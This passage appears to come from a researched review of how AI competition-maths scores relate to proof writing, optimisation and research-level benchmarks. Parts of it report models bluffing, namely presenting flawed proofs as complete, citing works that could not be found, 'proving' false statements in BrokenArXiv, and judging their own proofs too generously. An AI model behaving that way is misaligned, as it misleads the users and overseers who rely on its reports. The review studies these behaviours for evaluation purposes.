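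The best available cross-check, another inequality benchmark called IneqMath, does not suggest that Qwen3 is especially strong at extremal problems. When asked to find the best constant, an earlier version of Qwen3-235B was right 35.4% of the time, compared with 42.7% for the 14B DeepSeek-R1 model and 67.7% for the full DeepSeek-R1. This comparison is rough too, because a limit of 10,000 tokens may have hurt Qwen3 more than the others. ExtremBench is good evidence that a model can score above 90% on AIME25 and still fail many olympiad-style extremal problems, but weak evidence that solving such problems is a separate skill.

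### Checking the argument as well as the answer

In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) created IneqMath to test both a model's answers and the reasoning behind them. They commissioned 200 new test problems from medallists at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), so models are much less likely to have memorised them than textbook exercises.

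In 96 of the problems, the model must find the best constant in an inequality, such as the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b. This is an extremal problem in another form, because the largest C is the minimum of (a + b) ÷ √(ab), which is 2. In the other 104, the model is given two expressions and must choose from six options the relation that always holds between them.

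The researchers tested 29 models and graded their solutions with five automatic judges, most of which are language models given a narrow task. One judge checks the final answer. The others look for conclusions drawn from a few special cases, missing steps, improper rounding and calculation mistakes. A solution counts as fully correct only if it passes all five.

Grok 3 mini gave the right answer to 143 problems (71.5%), the most of any model, but only 12 of its solutions (6.0%) passed every check. On average across the models, 85.0% of solutions had a logical gap and 59.7% relied on special cases, for example by testing a = b = c and then asserting that the optimum must be there. Only 6.8% of solutions contained a calculation mistake, so the models rarely failed at the accurate calculation that AIME rewards.

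OpenAI's o3 had the highest fully correct score, 21.0%, even though it got only 37.0% of the final answers right. The limit of 10,000 tokens explains some of the low scores. With more tokens, o3 levelled off at around 31%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 6.0% under the limit but 43% in a separate experiment on 40 of the problems, and 48% after it criticised and revised its own solutions.

The judges also make mistakes. The three that check for special cases, logical gaps and rounding agreed with human markers 91% to 96% of the time, but the calculation judge agreed only 71% of the time. A solution has to pass every judge, so wrong rejections add up. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and models have since become much better at writing proofs, so these figures are out of date for current models. They still show that a model can score highly on extremal answers while giving very weak arguments.

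Newer work on inequalities often uses proofs that a computer can check. *IneqAgent* (2026) describes a system that writes such proofs in a language called Lean. Its tests include 74 tasks based on research papers and on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. Some of these tasks require a proof that a polynomial never exceeds, or never falls below, a certain value under given constraints, so a correct guess at the optimum gets no credit without a proof.

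### Building the best object

Finding a maximum or minimum also requires an example that reaches it. In the extremal problems above, the example is just a few numbers, but in others finding it is the hardest part.

A problem from a 2012 university contest asks for the smallest possible rank of a square matrix with zeros on its diagonal and positive numbers everywhere else. The rank is the number of rows that are independent of one another. For matrices with at least three rows, the answer is 3, which a model could easily guess. It is harder to find a matrix that works. One solution is to put (i − j)² in row i and column j. The diagonal entries are zero because i = j there, and all the others are positive. Expanding the square gives

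(i − j)² = i² − 2ij + j²

Each of the three terms on the right forms a matrix of rank 1, so the rank of their sum is at most 3.

*MATHCONSTRUCT* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) requires the matrix itself and checks it with a program. The benchmark, from some of the researchers behind MathArena, has 121 olympiad-level problems in which a model must construct an object with given properties. Thirty of them began as maximum or minimum problems. The researchers read about 3,500 competition problems to find suitable ones and rejected most of those whose answer was a single integer, because a model might guess it.

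The researchers also produced 455 versions of the problems by changing the numbers in them, for example by asking for a matrix of another size instead of a 10 × 10 one. The best model in the original study, o3-mini, solved 60.5% of the versions on average but solved every version of only 41.3% of the problems. At the time, the leading models scored about 87% on AIME 2024. In September 2025 the researchers added a result of 82.0% for GPT-5.

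A few models have scores on AIME, IneqMath and MathConstruct. The AIME scores are from Vals AI.

| Model | AIME 2024 and 2025 | IneqMath, right answer | IneqMath, fully correct | MathConstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| o1 | 71.5% | 62.5% | 8.0% | 44.9% |
| o3-mini | 86.5% | 62.5% | 9.5% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5 | 93.4% | not tested | not tested | 82.0% |

No pair of models changes order, although o1 and o3-mini tie on IneqMath answers. This suggests that AIME scores predict performance on contest-style optimisation when models' scores are far apart. However, all four models come from OpenAI, the evaluators may have used different settings, and most MathConstruct problems are not about optimisation.

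The ranking of models carries over from AIME to IneqMath better than the size of the gaps between them. On AIME, o3-mini was 15 points ahead of o1, but its lead in fully correct IneqMath solutions was 1.5 points, or three problems out of 200. GPT-4o did much better on IneqMath final answers than on AIME, partly because IneqMath answers are easier to guess. Always giving the most common answer would score 18.0%.

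### Long lists of numbers

Numerical search requires less insight than an olympiad problem but much more output. Guo and Bereyhi (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*, tested whether OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview can solve such problems by writing down the numbers themselves.

One task is to divide a fixed amount of power between K radio links to send as much data as possible. If link i has noise level fᵢ and receives power xᵢ, its data rate is

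log₂(1 + xᵢ ÷ fᵢ)

Each extra unit of power on a link helps less than the one before. The best solution, known as water-filling, is

xᵢ = μ − fᵢ if this is positive, and 0 otherwise

where μ is a level chosen so that the powers add up to the budget. The name comes from the picture of pouring water into a container with an uneven floor, where the deepest parts get the most water and the highest may stay dry.

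For example, suppose three links have noise levels of 1, 2 and 4, and the power budget is 3. The water level is μ = 3, so the links receive 2, 1 and 0. The total rate is log₂ 3 + log₂ 1.5 ≈ 2.17. Splitting the power equally gives a total rate of about 1.91, so the symmetric guess is wrong here too.

Guo and Bereyhi gave each model a description of the problem, a hint about its structure and an example of the output format. They tested 30 random cases at each size and compared the answers with those of an ordinary program. With small K, both models usually came close to the best solution. When K reached 90, only about half of o4-mini's answers were valid, meaning they had the right format and length and stayed within the budget. Gemini 3 Flash remained above 50% up to K = 170, but it found no optimal solutions from K = 190 onwards.

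The failures were mostly errors of execution. On smaller problems, the models often produced roughly the right pattern of powers but went slightly over the budget. On larger ones, they often wrote a list of the wrong length. A small chance of error on each number adds up over a long list, as it does with carrying in long sums, but would barely lower an AIME score.

The structure of the problem also affected accuracy. In a second task, the model had to maximise the data sent per unit of power, which the standard method does by solving a series of water-filling problems. With 40 links, o4-mini found the best solution in only about one in 30 cases.

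A third task was to find the point nearest a given target among those that satisfied several constraints. The numbers in each problem were randomly generated, and the task has no well-known formula like water-filling. Guo and Bereyhi tested only Gemini 3 Flash on it and allowed up to five attempts with feedback. At one level of tolerance, the model found a valid solution in 93.3% of cases with 30 variables but only 13.3% with 60. Most of the valid solutions were also optimal, so the main difficulty was satisfying the constraints precisely.

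Feedback helped considerably. With up to five attempts at the radio problem, Gemini 3 Flash found a valid solution in over 90% of cases at K = 200. An ordinary program solves the same problem in milliseconds, so there is little reason to use a language model alone. Guo and Bereyhi suggest using the language model to interpret the problem and propose solutions, and a conventional algorithm to enforce the constraints.

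### From words to a solver program

When a solver does the calculation, the language model's main job is to describe the problem correctly. Suppose a workshop earns $70 on each table and $30 on each chair. A table takes 4 hours to make, a chair takes 2, and the workshop has 40 hours. It must make at least four chairs for every table. With t tables and c chairs, the problem is

maximise 70t + 30c, with 4t + 2c ≤ 40 and c ≥ 4t

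where t and c are whole numbers, zero or more. The best plan is 3 tables and 14 chairs, for $630.

The usual risk is a mistake in translation. If a model writes t ≥ 4c instead of c ≥ 4t, the solver returns 10 tables, no chairs and $700. If the model leaves out the requirement that t and c be whole numbers, the solver returns 3⅓ tables, 13⅓ chairs and about $633. In both cases the program runs without errors and the solver correctly solves the problem it was given, but the workshop can't use the plan.

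Formulation benchmarks often mark only the solver's final value. *OptSkills* (2026) describes one of them, the Complex_LP part of Mamo, which has 211 undergraduate-level problems and compares the solver's value with the correct one. This resembles AIME's marking and has a similar weakness. A program that leaves out a constraint still gets full marks if the constraint doesn't affect the optimum in that example, but the program could fail when the numbers change.

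The fact that a program runs is weak evidence that its formulation is right. *OptimAI* (2025) presents a system of several cooperating AI agents, which scored 82.3% on the OptiBench formulation benchmark with DeepSeek-R1. More than 99% of the code it generated ran without errors, so most of its failures were programs that ran but solved the wrong problem.

Letting a model run and revise its program can greatly improve its accuracy on optimisation problems. *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 Qwen models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on 2,634 problems from nine benchmarks, comparing programs written in one attempt with a procedure in which the model runs its program, checks the result and revises it. Revising raised every model's average accuracy, by up to 49 points. Qwen models that used this procedure also beat four models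 of similar size that had been specially trained in optimisation. An AIME score based on a single written answer, without tools, gives little information about how well a model uses this kind of feedback.

### Large problems from operations research

A correct formulation can still take too long to solve. A delivery company may have thousands of possible routes, and a solver given the whole problem at once may not finish in time. Specialists in operations research, the field that studies such decisions, look for ways to split a problem up or find good solutions quickly.

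*FrontierOR* (2026) tests models on 180 optimisation tasks from papers published between 1992 and 2025. The larger version of a typical task has about 40,000 variables and 18,000 constraints. The model receives only a description in words and the data formats, and must write a complete program. The program then runs on five large cases per task, with one processor core and a one-hour limit.

The paper compares each program with a straightforward use of Gurobi, a leading commercial solver. A program succeeds on a case if it takes no longer than Gurobi and finds a solution that satisfies all the constraints and whose value is at most 1% worse than Gurobi's. The table gives results for seven of the twelve models.

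| Model | Program runs | Satisfies constraints | Also within 1% of Gurobi | Also as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 99% | 69% | 60% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 58% | 44% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 46% | 42% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 34% | 29% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 28% | 22% | 16% |
| GLM-5.2 | 92% | 30% | 22% | 14% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 9% | 8% | 4% |

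GLM-5.2 scored much higher than DeepSeek-R1 on AIME, but the two models did about equally well on FrontierOR. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, 17 months after DeepSeek-R1, and its developer reported 99.2% on AIME 2026. DeepSeek-R1 scored 80.0% on AIME 2024 in tests by Huang and colleagues. DeepSeek-R1's two-point lead on FrontierOR in the last column is well within the range of chance.

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 85.8% to 78.3% on the final-answer competitions in *Beyond Benchmarks*, but Claude did better on FrontierOR, where its programs satisfied the constraints in 58% of cases and Gemini's in 46%. The standard error of the FrontierOR difference is about 5 points even if all five cases of a task succeed or fail together, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. The reversal also fits Epoch AI's finding that Claude models were relatively stronger at agentic work than at advanced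 mathematics. However, Claude Opus 4.6 helped to write FrontierOR's task descriptions, which might favour Claude models.

These comparisons are better evidence than ExtremBench that strong AIME scores don't carry over to optimisation problems, but they concern a different skill. A model can fail on FrontierOR because it omits a capacity limit, writes its output in the wrong format or chooses a slow algorithm. FrontierOR reports that misstated constraints and wrong formats were the most common errors. AIME doesn't test whether a model can avoid such errors, since its problems are short, use few variables and state every condition in precise mathematical language.

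Many of the failures also disappeared when a model could revise the programs. On the 50 hardest tasks, the best one-shot programs succeeded in 51% of cases. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol improve those programs in up to 20 attempts per task, with feedback on one of the five cases. With the best of three methods, the success rate on the other four cases rose to 78%. That 27-point gain is larger than the 15-point gap between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the two best models on those tasks without revision.

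## Does a correct final answer show that a model can prove the result?

In the IneqMath tests, models often found the right answer to an inequality problem but justified it badly. The same can happen in other parts of mathematics. One problem from the 2025 USAMO asks for which positive whole numbers k the expression

(C(n, 0)ᵏ + C(n, 1)ᵏ + … + C(n, n)ᵏ) ÷ (n + 1)

is a whole number for every positive whole number n. Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i objects from n. For n = 2 the expression is (2ᵏ + 2) ÷ 3, which is a whole number only if k is even, so no odd k works. For k = 4, the values at n = 2, 3 and 4 are 6, 41 and 362. A solver who stopped there might guess "all even k", which is correct. But three values for one k prove nothing about k = 6 or n = 1,000, and showing that every even k works is the hard part of the problem.

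Patterns in small cases can also mislead. If every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, and no three lines cross at the same point inside, then one to five points divide the disc into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Six points give 31 regions, not the 32 that doubling would give. Guessing is still a sensible tactic on AIME, because a wrong answer scores the same as a blank. A solver can also reach the right answer by assuming that a figure is symmetrical, or by using a true step without being able to justify it.

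### How people mark a proof

The USAMO and the IMO both have six problems worth 7 points each, so the maximum score is 42. Markers follow a scheme that divides the 7 points among the main steps of a proof.

The opening problem of the 2025 USAMO fixes two positive whole numbers, k and d. The task is to prove that if n is odd and large enough, every digit of nᵏ in base 2n is greater than d. The case k = 2 takes one line:

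n² = ((n − 1) ÷ 2) × 2n + n

The two digits are (n − 1) ÷ 2 and n, and both exceed d once n is greater than 2d + 1. This doesn't prove the claim for k = 3 or k = 300, and the problem has no final answer that a model could guess.

The USAMO does not publish official marking schemes, so Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues wrote their own for *Proof or Bluff?* (2025). For this problem, they gave 1 point for a general formula for each digit, 3 for rewriting the formula in a form that is easy to bound, 2 for the bound and 1 for choosing a large enough threshold for n. A proof that never shows that nᵏ has at most k digits loses the last point.

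According to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, the coordinators who set the official marks at the IMO use confidential marking schemes, hear from the leaders of the national teams, and consult one another to keep the marks consistent.

### The 2025 USAMO

Petrov and colleagues gave the 2025 problems to leading reasoning models within hours of their release, and later versions of the study covered 11 models. Each model attempted every problem four times and was told to include all the steps of the proof. The four judges had been on national IMO teams or had reached the final stage of selection for them. Two judges marked each solution independently.

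The scores were very low for models that did well on AIME. OpenAI's o3-mini, which scored 86% on AIME, averaged 0.9 points out of 42, or 2%. DeepSeek-R1, which scored 80%, averaged 2.0 points, or 5%. Seven of the 11 models scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 solutions, an attempt by Grok 3 at the first problem, earned full marks.

The other four models, o4-mini, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1, scored between 19% and 30%, with most of their points from the two easiest problems. Sources conflict on whether Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about 25%, came out before the problems. Petrov and colleagues count it among the models that did. *Beyond Benchmarks* gives the best score among those models as just below 5%, which implies that Gemini came out afterwards.

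The judges recorded the first serious mistake in each failed solution, and faulty logic was the most common type. In one example, Claude 3.7 had to choose a number that would make several coefficients of a polynomial all nonzero. It wrote that two candidate numbers could not both make the same coefficient zero, so one of them must make every coefficient nonzero. This doesn't follow, because each candidate could make a different coefficient zero.

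Other solutions dismissed essential steps as "trivial" or assumed that a pattern from small cases would continue. Models often tried the same wrong strategy in all four attempts at a problem. In all four attempts at the sixth problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited works that the judges could not find. The models were generally good at calculation, although the original DeepSeek-R1 made more algebra mistakes than the others.

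Some errors seemed to come from training that rewards final answers. On the problem about even k, for example, the model QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition. It then decided the answer had to be a single integer and gave "2" as its final answer.

Petrov and colleagues note that human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem. The models almost always presented their solutions as complete. The only notable exceptions were two attempts in which o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous proof.

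### The same problems, marked both ways

A drop from 86% on AIME to 2% on the USAMO does not measure how much models struggle with proof. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) points out that the problems get harder at the same time as the marking changes. To separate the two effects, researchers have to check both the answer and the argument on the same problems. The two rates are related by

share with a valid proof = share with a right answer × share of right answers with a valid proof

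*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined the reasoning in QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1's solutions to 146 competition problems that have a final answer. Mathematics graduate students with contest experience checked the reasoning, and each judgement went through three rounds of review. The models got 80.1% of the answers right, but only 49.6% of those right answers came with sound reasoning, so 39.7% of all solutions (0.801 × 0.496) were sound.

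| Source of problems | Problems | Right answer | Sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 88.1% | 47.5% |
| OpenMathReasoning, a collection of online contest problems | 56 | 92.9% | 53.6% |
| IMO | 31 | 41.9% | 0% |

None of the 13 correct answers to IMO problems came with a sound argument. In a sample this small, a true rate of sound arguments of up to about 20% could still produce none by chance. The grading was also strict. A solution failed if any step didn't follow from what came before, so a small gap that might lose one point at an olympiad counted the same as a hopeless attempt.

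Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *The Open Proof Corpus* and found that the gap depends heavily on the model. Their collection contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 problems, and 13 judges marked each proof as correct or incorrect. The judges' instructions defined which omissions a correct proof could contain, so that they would not be too strict.

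Researchers collected model solutions to 112 final-answer problems from MathArena, kept only those with the right answer, and had judges check the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy. Requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini's accuracy by only about 8 points but o3's by almost 30, and only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof. With 112 problems, the roughly 20-point difference between the two drops has a standard error of about 6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

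These figures also help explain the low USAMO scores. On the MathArena problems, o3 scored 59.5% for valid proofs, but it earned 22% of the points on the USAMO. Requiring a proof lowered o3's score by almost 30 percentage points, and the harder USAMO problems lowered it by nearly 40 more. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, requiring a proof made little difference, and harder problems account for most of the drop. The comparison is rough because the USAMO gives partial credit, but it suggests that difficulty contributed at least as much to the 2025 results as a special weakness in proof did.

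### From below 5% to 98%

A year later, the best models earned nearly full marks on olympiad proofs. GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO, losing only 3 of 168 points over four attempts at each problem. GPT-5.4's 95.2% is slightly better evidence, because that model came out in the same month as the exam, while GPT-5.5 came out in April, after the problems were public.

Both models and people helped mark the 2026 exam. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview drafted a marking scheme for each problem from several reference solutions, and the MathArena team rewrote most of these schemes substantially. Gemini also put every proof into a standard format so that presentation would not influence the marks. Three models, which could run code, then marked each proof. If their marks were close, the lowest one counted. If not, each model saw all three evaluations and marked the proof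 again, and the lowest revised mark counted. Finally, people reviewed every solution.

The review was less thorough for the two geometry problems, where many models wrote pages of algebra. The reviewers assumed that the three grading models had together found every mistake in these solutions, and mainly checked that similar mistakes received the same deduction. If all three grading models missed an error, the final score was too high.

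At the 2025 Putnam, a contest for strong undergraduates, the contest's own graders marked AI solutions with the same scheme they used for students. DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale scored 86% on the 12 problems, each worth 10 points, which would have placed it among the top three human participants. It ran inside DeepSeekMath-V2, a scaffold that organises repeated calls to the model, so the score reflects the whole system rather than a single attempt by the model. The MathArena team fixed the formatting of the solutions but did not change the mathematics. The graders knew that the solutions came from AI systems but not which ones. At another contest, Miklós Schweitzer 2025, the markers were not told that any entries came from AI.

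Systems have also improved at the IMO, where Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's each scored 35 out of 42 in July 2025, enough for a gold medal. Dawn (2025) quotes the IMO's president confirming DeepMind's score and praising its proofs as clear and precise. But the marking was less orderly than it was for students. According to the coordinator's account, company representatives at the closing party asked coordinators to evaluate solutions on the spot from laptops.

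*RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese company RedNote, solved all six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2026, for a full score of 42 points. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that Huawei's Celia and seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks. RedNote's model worked under a time limit and without human help, and the company submitted its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading.

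### Similar answers, different proofs

The best models can now write good proofs, but other models with good final answers may not be able to. The table gives results from *Beyond Benchmarks* for seven models. The final-answer column averages several competitions, some of them much harder than AIME.

| Model | Final-answer competitions | USAMO 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8% | 74.4% |
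| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 66.1% | 44.6% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.86, so final-answer scores predict the order of these models on proofs quite well. The scores are much worse at predicting the size of the gaps between models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are 4 points apart on final answers and 48 points apart on proofs. Claude also accounts for most of the disagreement in ranking, and without it the correlation rises to 0.94.

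Claude Opus 4.6 had a nearly perfect score on AIME 2026, but anyone who chose it to write proofs because of that score would probably have been disappointed. It scored below two open models on proofs. Claude is a closed model, so this result is an exception to the MathArena researchers' observation that open models trail closed ones by more on benchmarks that require more than a final answer.

A gap of 48 percentage points on the USAMO is worth about three problems. It could come from three problems that GPT-5.4 always solved and Claude always missed. If two models were equally good overall but differed on three problems, one of them would solve all three a quarter of the time. The 2026 result is therefore weak evidence about these two models in particular. The difference between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 112 problems is much better evidence that models with similar final-answer scores can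 differ in their ability to write proofs.

### How reliable are the judges?

Human judges make mistakes too. Two people marked about a tenth of the proofs in the Open Proof Corpus, and they agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge is wrong with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives p = 5%. The true error rate may be higher, because the judges are probably not fully independent. Most disagreements arose when one judge overlooked a mistake, and both may miss a mistake that is hard to spot.

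Early attempts to use models instead of people to grade proofs went badly. Petrov and colleagues gave three models a grading scheme, a correct solution and an example of grading, and had them grade the 2025 USAMO solutions. Human judges gave o3-mini's solutions 0.9 points out of 42, but o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5.

o4-mini's marks were closer to those of the human judges but less even-handed. Its totals exceeded the human ones by an average of 8.5 points for the four OpenAI models and 2.8 for the other seven. This may reflect a bias towards models from the same company. It may also reflect presentation, since Petrov and colleagues found that OpenAI's models wrote more clearly, and a clearly written false proof may be more convincing.

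By late 2025, some models were about as good as people at a simpler task, deciding whether a proof is correct. On 292 proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues found that GPT-5 matched the human verdict 89.3% of the time, and 90.8% when they took the majority verdict of five tries. GPT-4.1 matched it 61.4% of the time. That is worse than rejecting every proof, which would have scored 64% because 36% of the proofs were correct.

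Models were often worst at judging their own proofs. o3 was right between 84.8% and 87.8% of the time when it judged proofs by three other models, but only 76.9% of the time when it judged its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were also less accurate at judging their own proofs, while Qwen3-235B was not. This is a problem for systems that use one model both to write proofs and to check them.

We can estimate how judging errors change a score. Let p be the true share of valid proofs, m the share of valid proofs that the judge rejects and f the share of invalid proofs that the judge accepts. Then

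observed score = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

If m and f are both 10%, a true score of 5% becomes 14%, and a true score of 98% becomes 88%. These errors move the scores closer together but don't change the order of the models. *Beyond Benchmarks* argues that bias is worse than noise because a judge that favours some models can put them in the wrong order, however accurate it is on the rest.

Model judges in 2026 still tended to mark proofs too high, especially weaker ones. All three judges gave GPT-5.4's USAMO proofs almost the same mark as they received after human review. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave its own proofs 85.7%, compared with 74.4% after review, and it overmarked Claude Opus 4.6's proofs by even more. With Gemini as the only judge, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude would have been 29 percentage points instead of 48.

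Taking the lowest of three marks corrected most of this. For the proofs by GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude, the resulting marks were within 0.6 points of the final ones. The reviewers could read the models' explanations before deciding, which makes the agreement somewhat less impressive. Proofs in a language that a computer can check don't need a judge, but are harder for models to write.

### A separate skill or an untrained one?

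The poor results of 2025 have two common explanations. One is that writing proofs is a separate skill, which models with high AIME scores lacked. The other is that these models had most of the mathematics they needed, but their developers had not yet trained them to write complete and careful arguments.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* supports the second explanation. In March 2025, its author wrote that o3-mini seemed to have much of the "raw material" for many USAMO problems, and that minor improvements would probably be enough to solve them. Google's Deep Think later solved one of the harder problems he had in mind. He sees Deep Think's results on the 2025 USAMO and IMO as realising this potential.

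The Open Proof Corpus tested o4-mini on a set of hard problems, and a single attempt produced a correct proof 26% of the time. When the model wrote eight proofs of each problem and compared them in pairs, as in a tournament, the winning proof was correct 47% of the time. Without further training, o4-mini could therefore write correct proofs for many problems on which a single attempt usually failed, and it could often recognise the better proofs.

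Training a model to check proofs also turned out to be easy. Dekoninck and colleagues trained a small 8-billion-parameter model on their human verdicts, and its accuracy at judging proofs rose from 70.7% to 83.8%. The test proofs resembled the training proofs, which may have inflated the gain, but the model also improved on less similar proofs.

DeepSeek-R1's May 2025 update is weaker evidence. It raised the model's USAMO score from 2.0 to 12.6 points in a few months, but the problems had been public since March, so its training data may have included solutions. However, memorised solutions would probably have helped on most of the problems, whereas nearly all of the gain came from the two easiest.

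Lack of training in proof can't fully explain models' low proof scores. On the four harder problems of the 2025 USAMO, even the best models earned almost nothing, often because they never found a workable approach, and better writing would not have fixed that. Models have since become much better at finding ideas, for hard final-answer problems as well as proofs. In August 2025, the MathArena team collected 12 competition problems that four leading models had failed in every attempt. By spring 2026, the best score on that set was 80%. AIME was already too easy to measure most of this progress, so AIME scores barely moved while proof scores seemed to jump.

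According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI described the system behind its 2025 IMO result as a general reasoning model that used only general-purpose techniques. If so, models may not need a specialised method to learn to write proofs, although this leaves open how many proofs were in the training data.

The evidence therefore favours the second explanation for the gap between right answers and valid proofs on the same problems. It also favours greater general ability as the explanation for much of the later rise in olympiad scores. Someone choosing a model still has to treat proof as a separate skill, because some developers have trained it better than others.

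## Do competition scores predict performance on research-level mathematics?

Olympiad problems are hard, but someone has already solved each of them, and the solution usually fits on a few pages. A mathematician doing research may not know which earlier papers matter or whether existing methods are enough. No benchmark covers all of these difficulties, so evaluators test the parts of research that they can grade.

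### Three tests made from new papers

*Beyond Benchmarks* describes three tests that the MathArena team makes from recent papers on arXiv, a site where mathematicians post their work. The team adds problems from new papers every one to three months, so models are unlikely to have seen the results in training.

ArXivMath has 103 questions, each with a definite answer such as a number or a formula. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reads the abstracts of new papers and drafts about 200 questions a month. It then discards questions that make no sense without the paper or whose answer follows from earlier work. A member of the team reviews the rest and keeps about 30 a month. Models can't search the web during the test, because they could otherwise look up the paper.

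BrokenArXiv contains 87 false statements, each made by Gemini from a true result in a paper's abstract by changing it into something plausible that the original contradicts. For example, if a paper shows that some maps of a certain kind need four colours, the altered statement might be that three colours are always enough. The model being tested is told only to try to prove the statement. It succeeds if it recognises that the statement is false or admits that it can't prove it, and fails if it offers a proof. It gets partial credit if it adds an assumption that makes the statement true without saying so. Another language model marks the answers, which is easy because any claimed proof must be wrong.

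In ArXivLean, models try to prove 41 theorems in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. They can run code, search Lean's libraries and save intermediate results.

| Model | Final-answer competitions | ArXivMath | BrokenArXiv | ArXivLean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 74.1% | 71.7% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8% | 66.4% | 16.2% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 67.0% | 37.7% | 17.1% |
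| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 58.0% | 4.5% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 59.8% | 14.2% | not tested |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 56.2% | 13.7% | not tested |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 66.1% | 45.0% | 9.2% | 0.0% |

The order on ArXivMath is almost the same as on final-answer competitions. GPT-5.4 moves ahead of Gemini, and DeepSeek moves ahead of Claude. Four models are each one place out, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the rank correlation is

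ρ = 1 − 6 × 4 ÷ (7 × 48) = 0.93

For BrokenArXiv the squared differences add up to 14, which gives 0.75. The proofs of the 2026 USAMO fall in between, at 0.86.

Seven models are a very small sample. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.6 to 0.99 for ArXivMath and from about 0 to 0.96 for BrokenArXiv. The order of the three correlations could easily be due to chance.

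These correlations are also weak evidence about AIME on its own, because the final-answer column includes much harder problems, and those account for much of the difference between the models' scores. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are 14 points apart in that column, although both had nearly perfect scores on AIME 2026.

The shared format may explain part of the 0.93 correlation. Like the competitions, ArXivMath is graded only on a short answer, so a model that often finds answers it can't justify would do well on both. Across the same seven models, USAMO proof scores have a rank correlation of 0.96 with both ArXivMath and BrokenArXiv. This is not meaningfully higher than the short-answer competitions' correlation with ArXivMath, but it is much higher than their correlation with BrokenArXiv, mostly because of one model.

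ArXivLean has scores for only four of the seven models, too few for a useful correlation. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 each proved the equivalent of seven theorems, Gemini six, and Step 3.5 Flash none. The MathArena researchers point out that a single problem may take thousands of lines of Lean, so a low score doesn't mean a model fails to understand the theorem.

### Proving what is false

Claude Opus 4.6 came fourth on final answers and last on BrokenArXiv. A mathematician who gave it a false lemma would nearly always have received a "proof" of it. Claude accounts for 9 of the 14 in the sum of squared rank differences, and without it the correlation rises to 0.94. Its last place is uncertain because Step 3.5 Flash did better by only about four statements, but the 12-point gap between Claude and Gemini is larger than chance would usually produce.

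Most of the other models did badly too. The exception was GPT-5.5, which came out only a month after GPT-5.4 but scored 34 points higher on BrokenArXiv. On ArXivMath it scored just 7 points higher. That suggests BrokenArXiv measures how a model responds when it can't do what the user asked more than how much mathematics it can do. The prompt also encourages bluffing, since "try to prove" sounds like an order. The researchers chose this wording over "prove or disprove" to measure how often models bluff.

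AIME can't reveal this habit, because a model never gains a point there by admitting that it is stuck.

### A hundred questions from Leipzig

In April and May 2026, 49 mathematicians wrote 100 questions based on published research, most of them at a three-day workshop in Leipzig. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes the questions and how well models answered them.

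One problem is to count the ways to arrange the numbers from 1 to 20 in a row so that exactly 30 pairs are in the wrong order and no four of the numbers, read from left to right, have the relative order 1-3-2-4 or 2-3-1-4. The answer is a whole number, as on AIME. But there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, far too many to check one by one, so the solver needs some theory or a clever algorithm.

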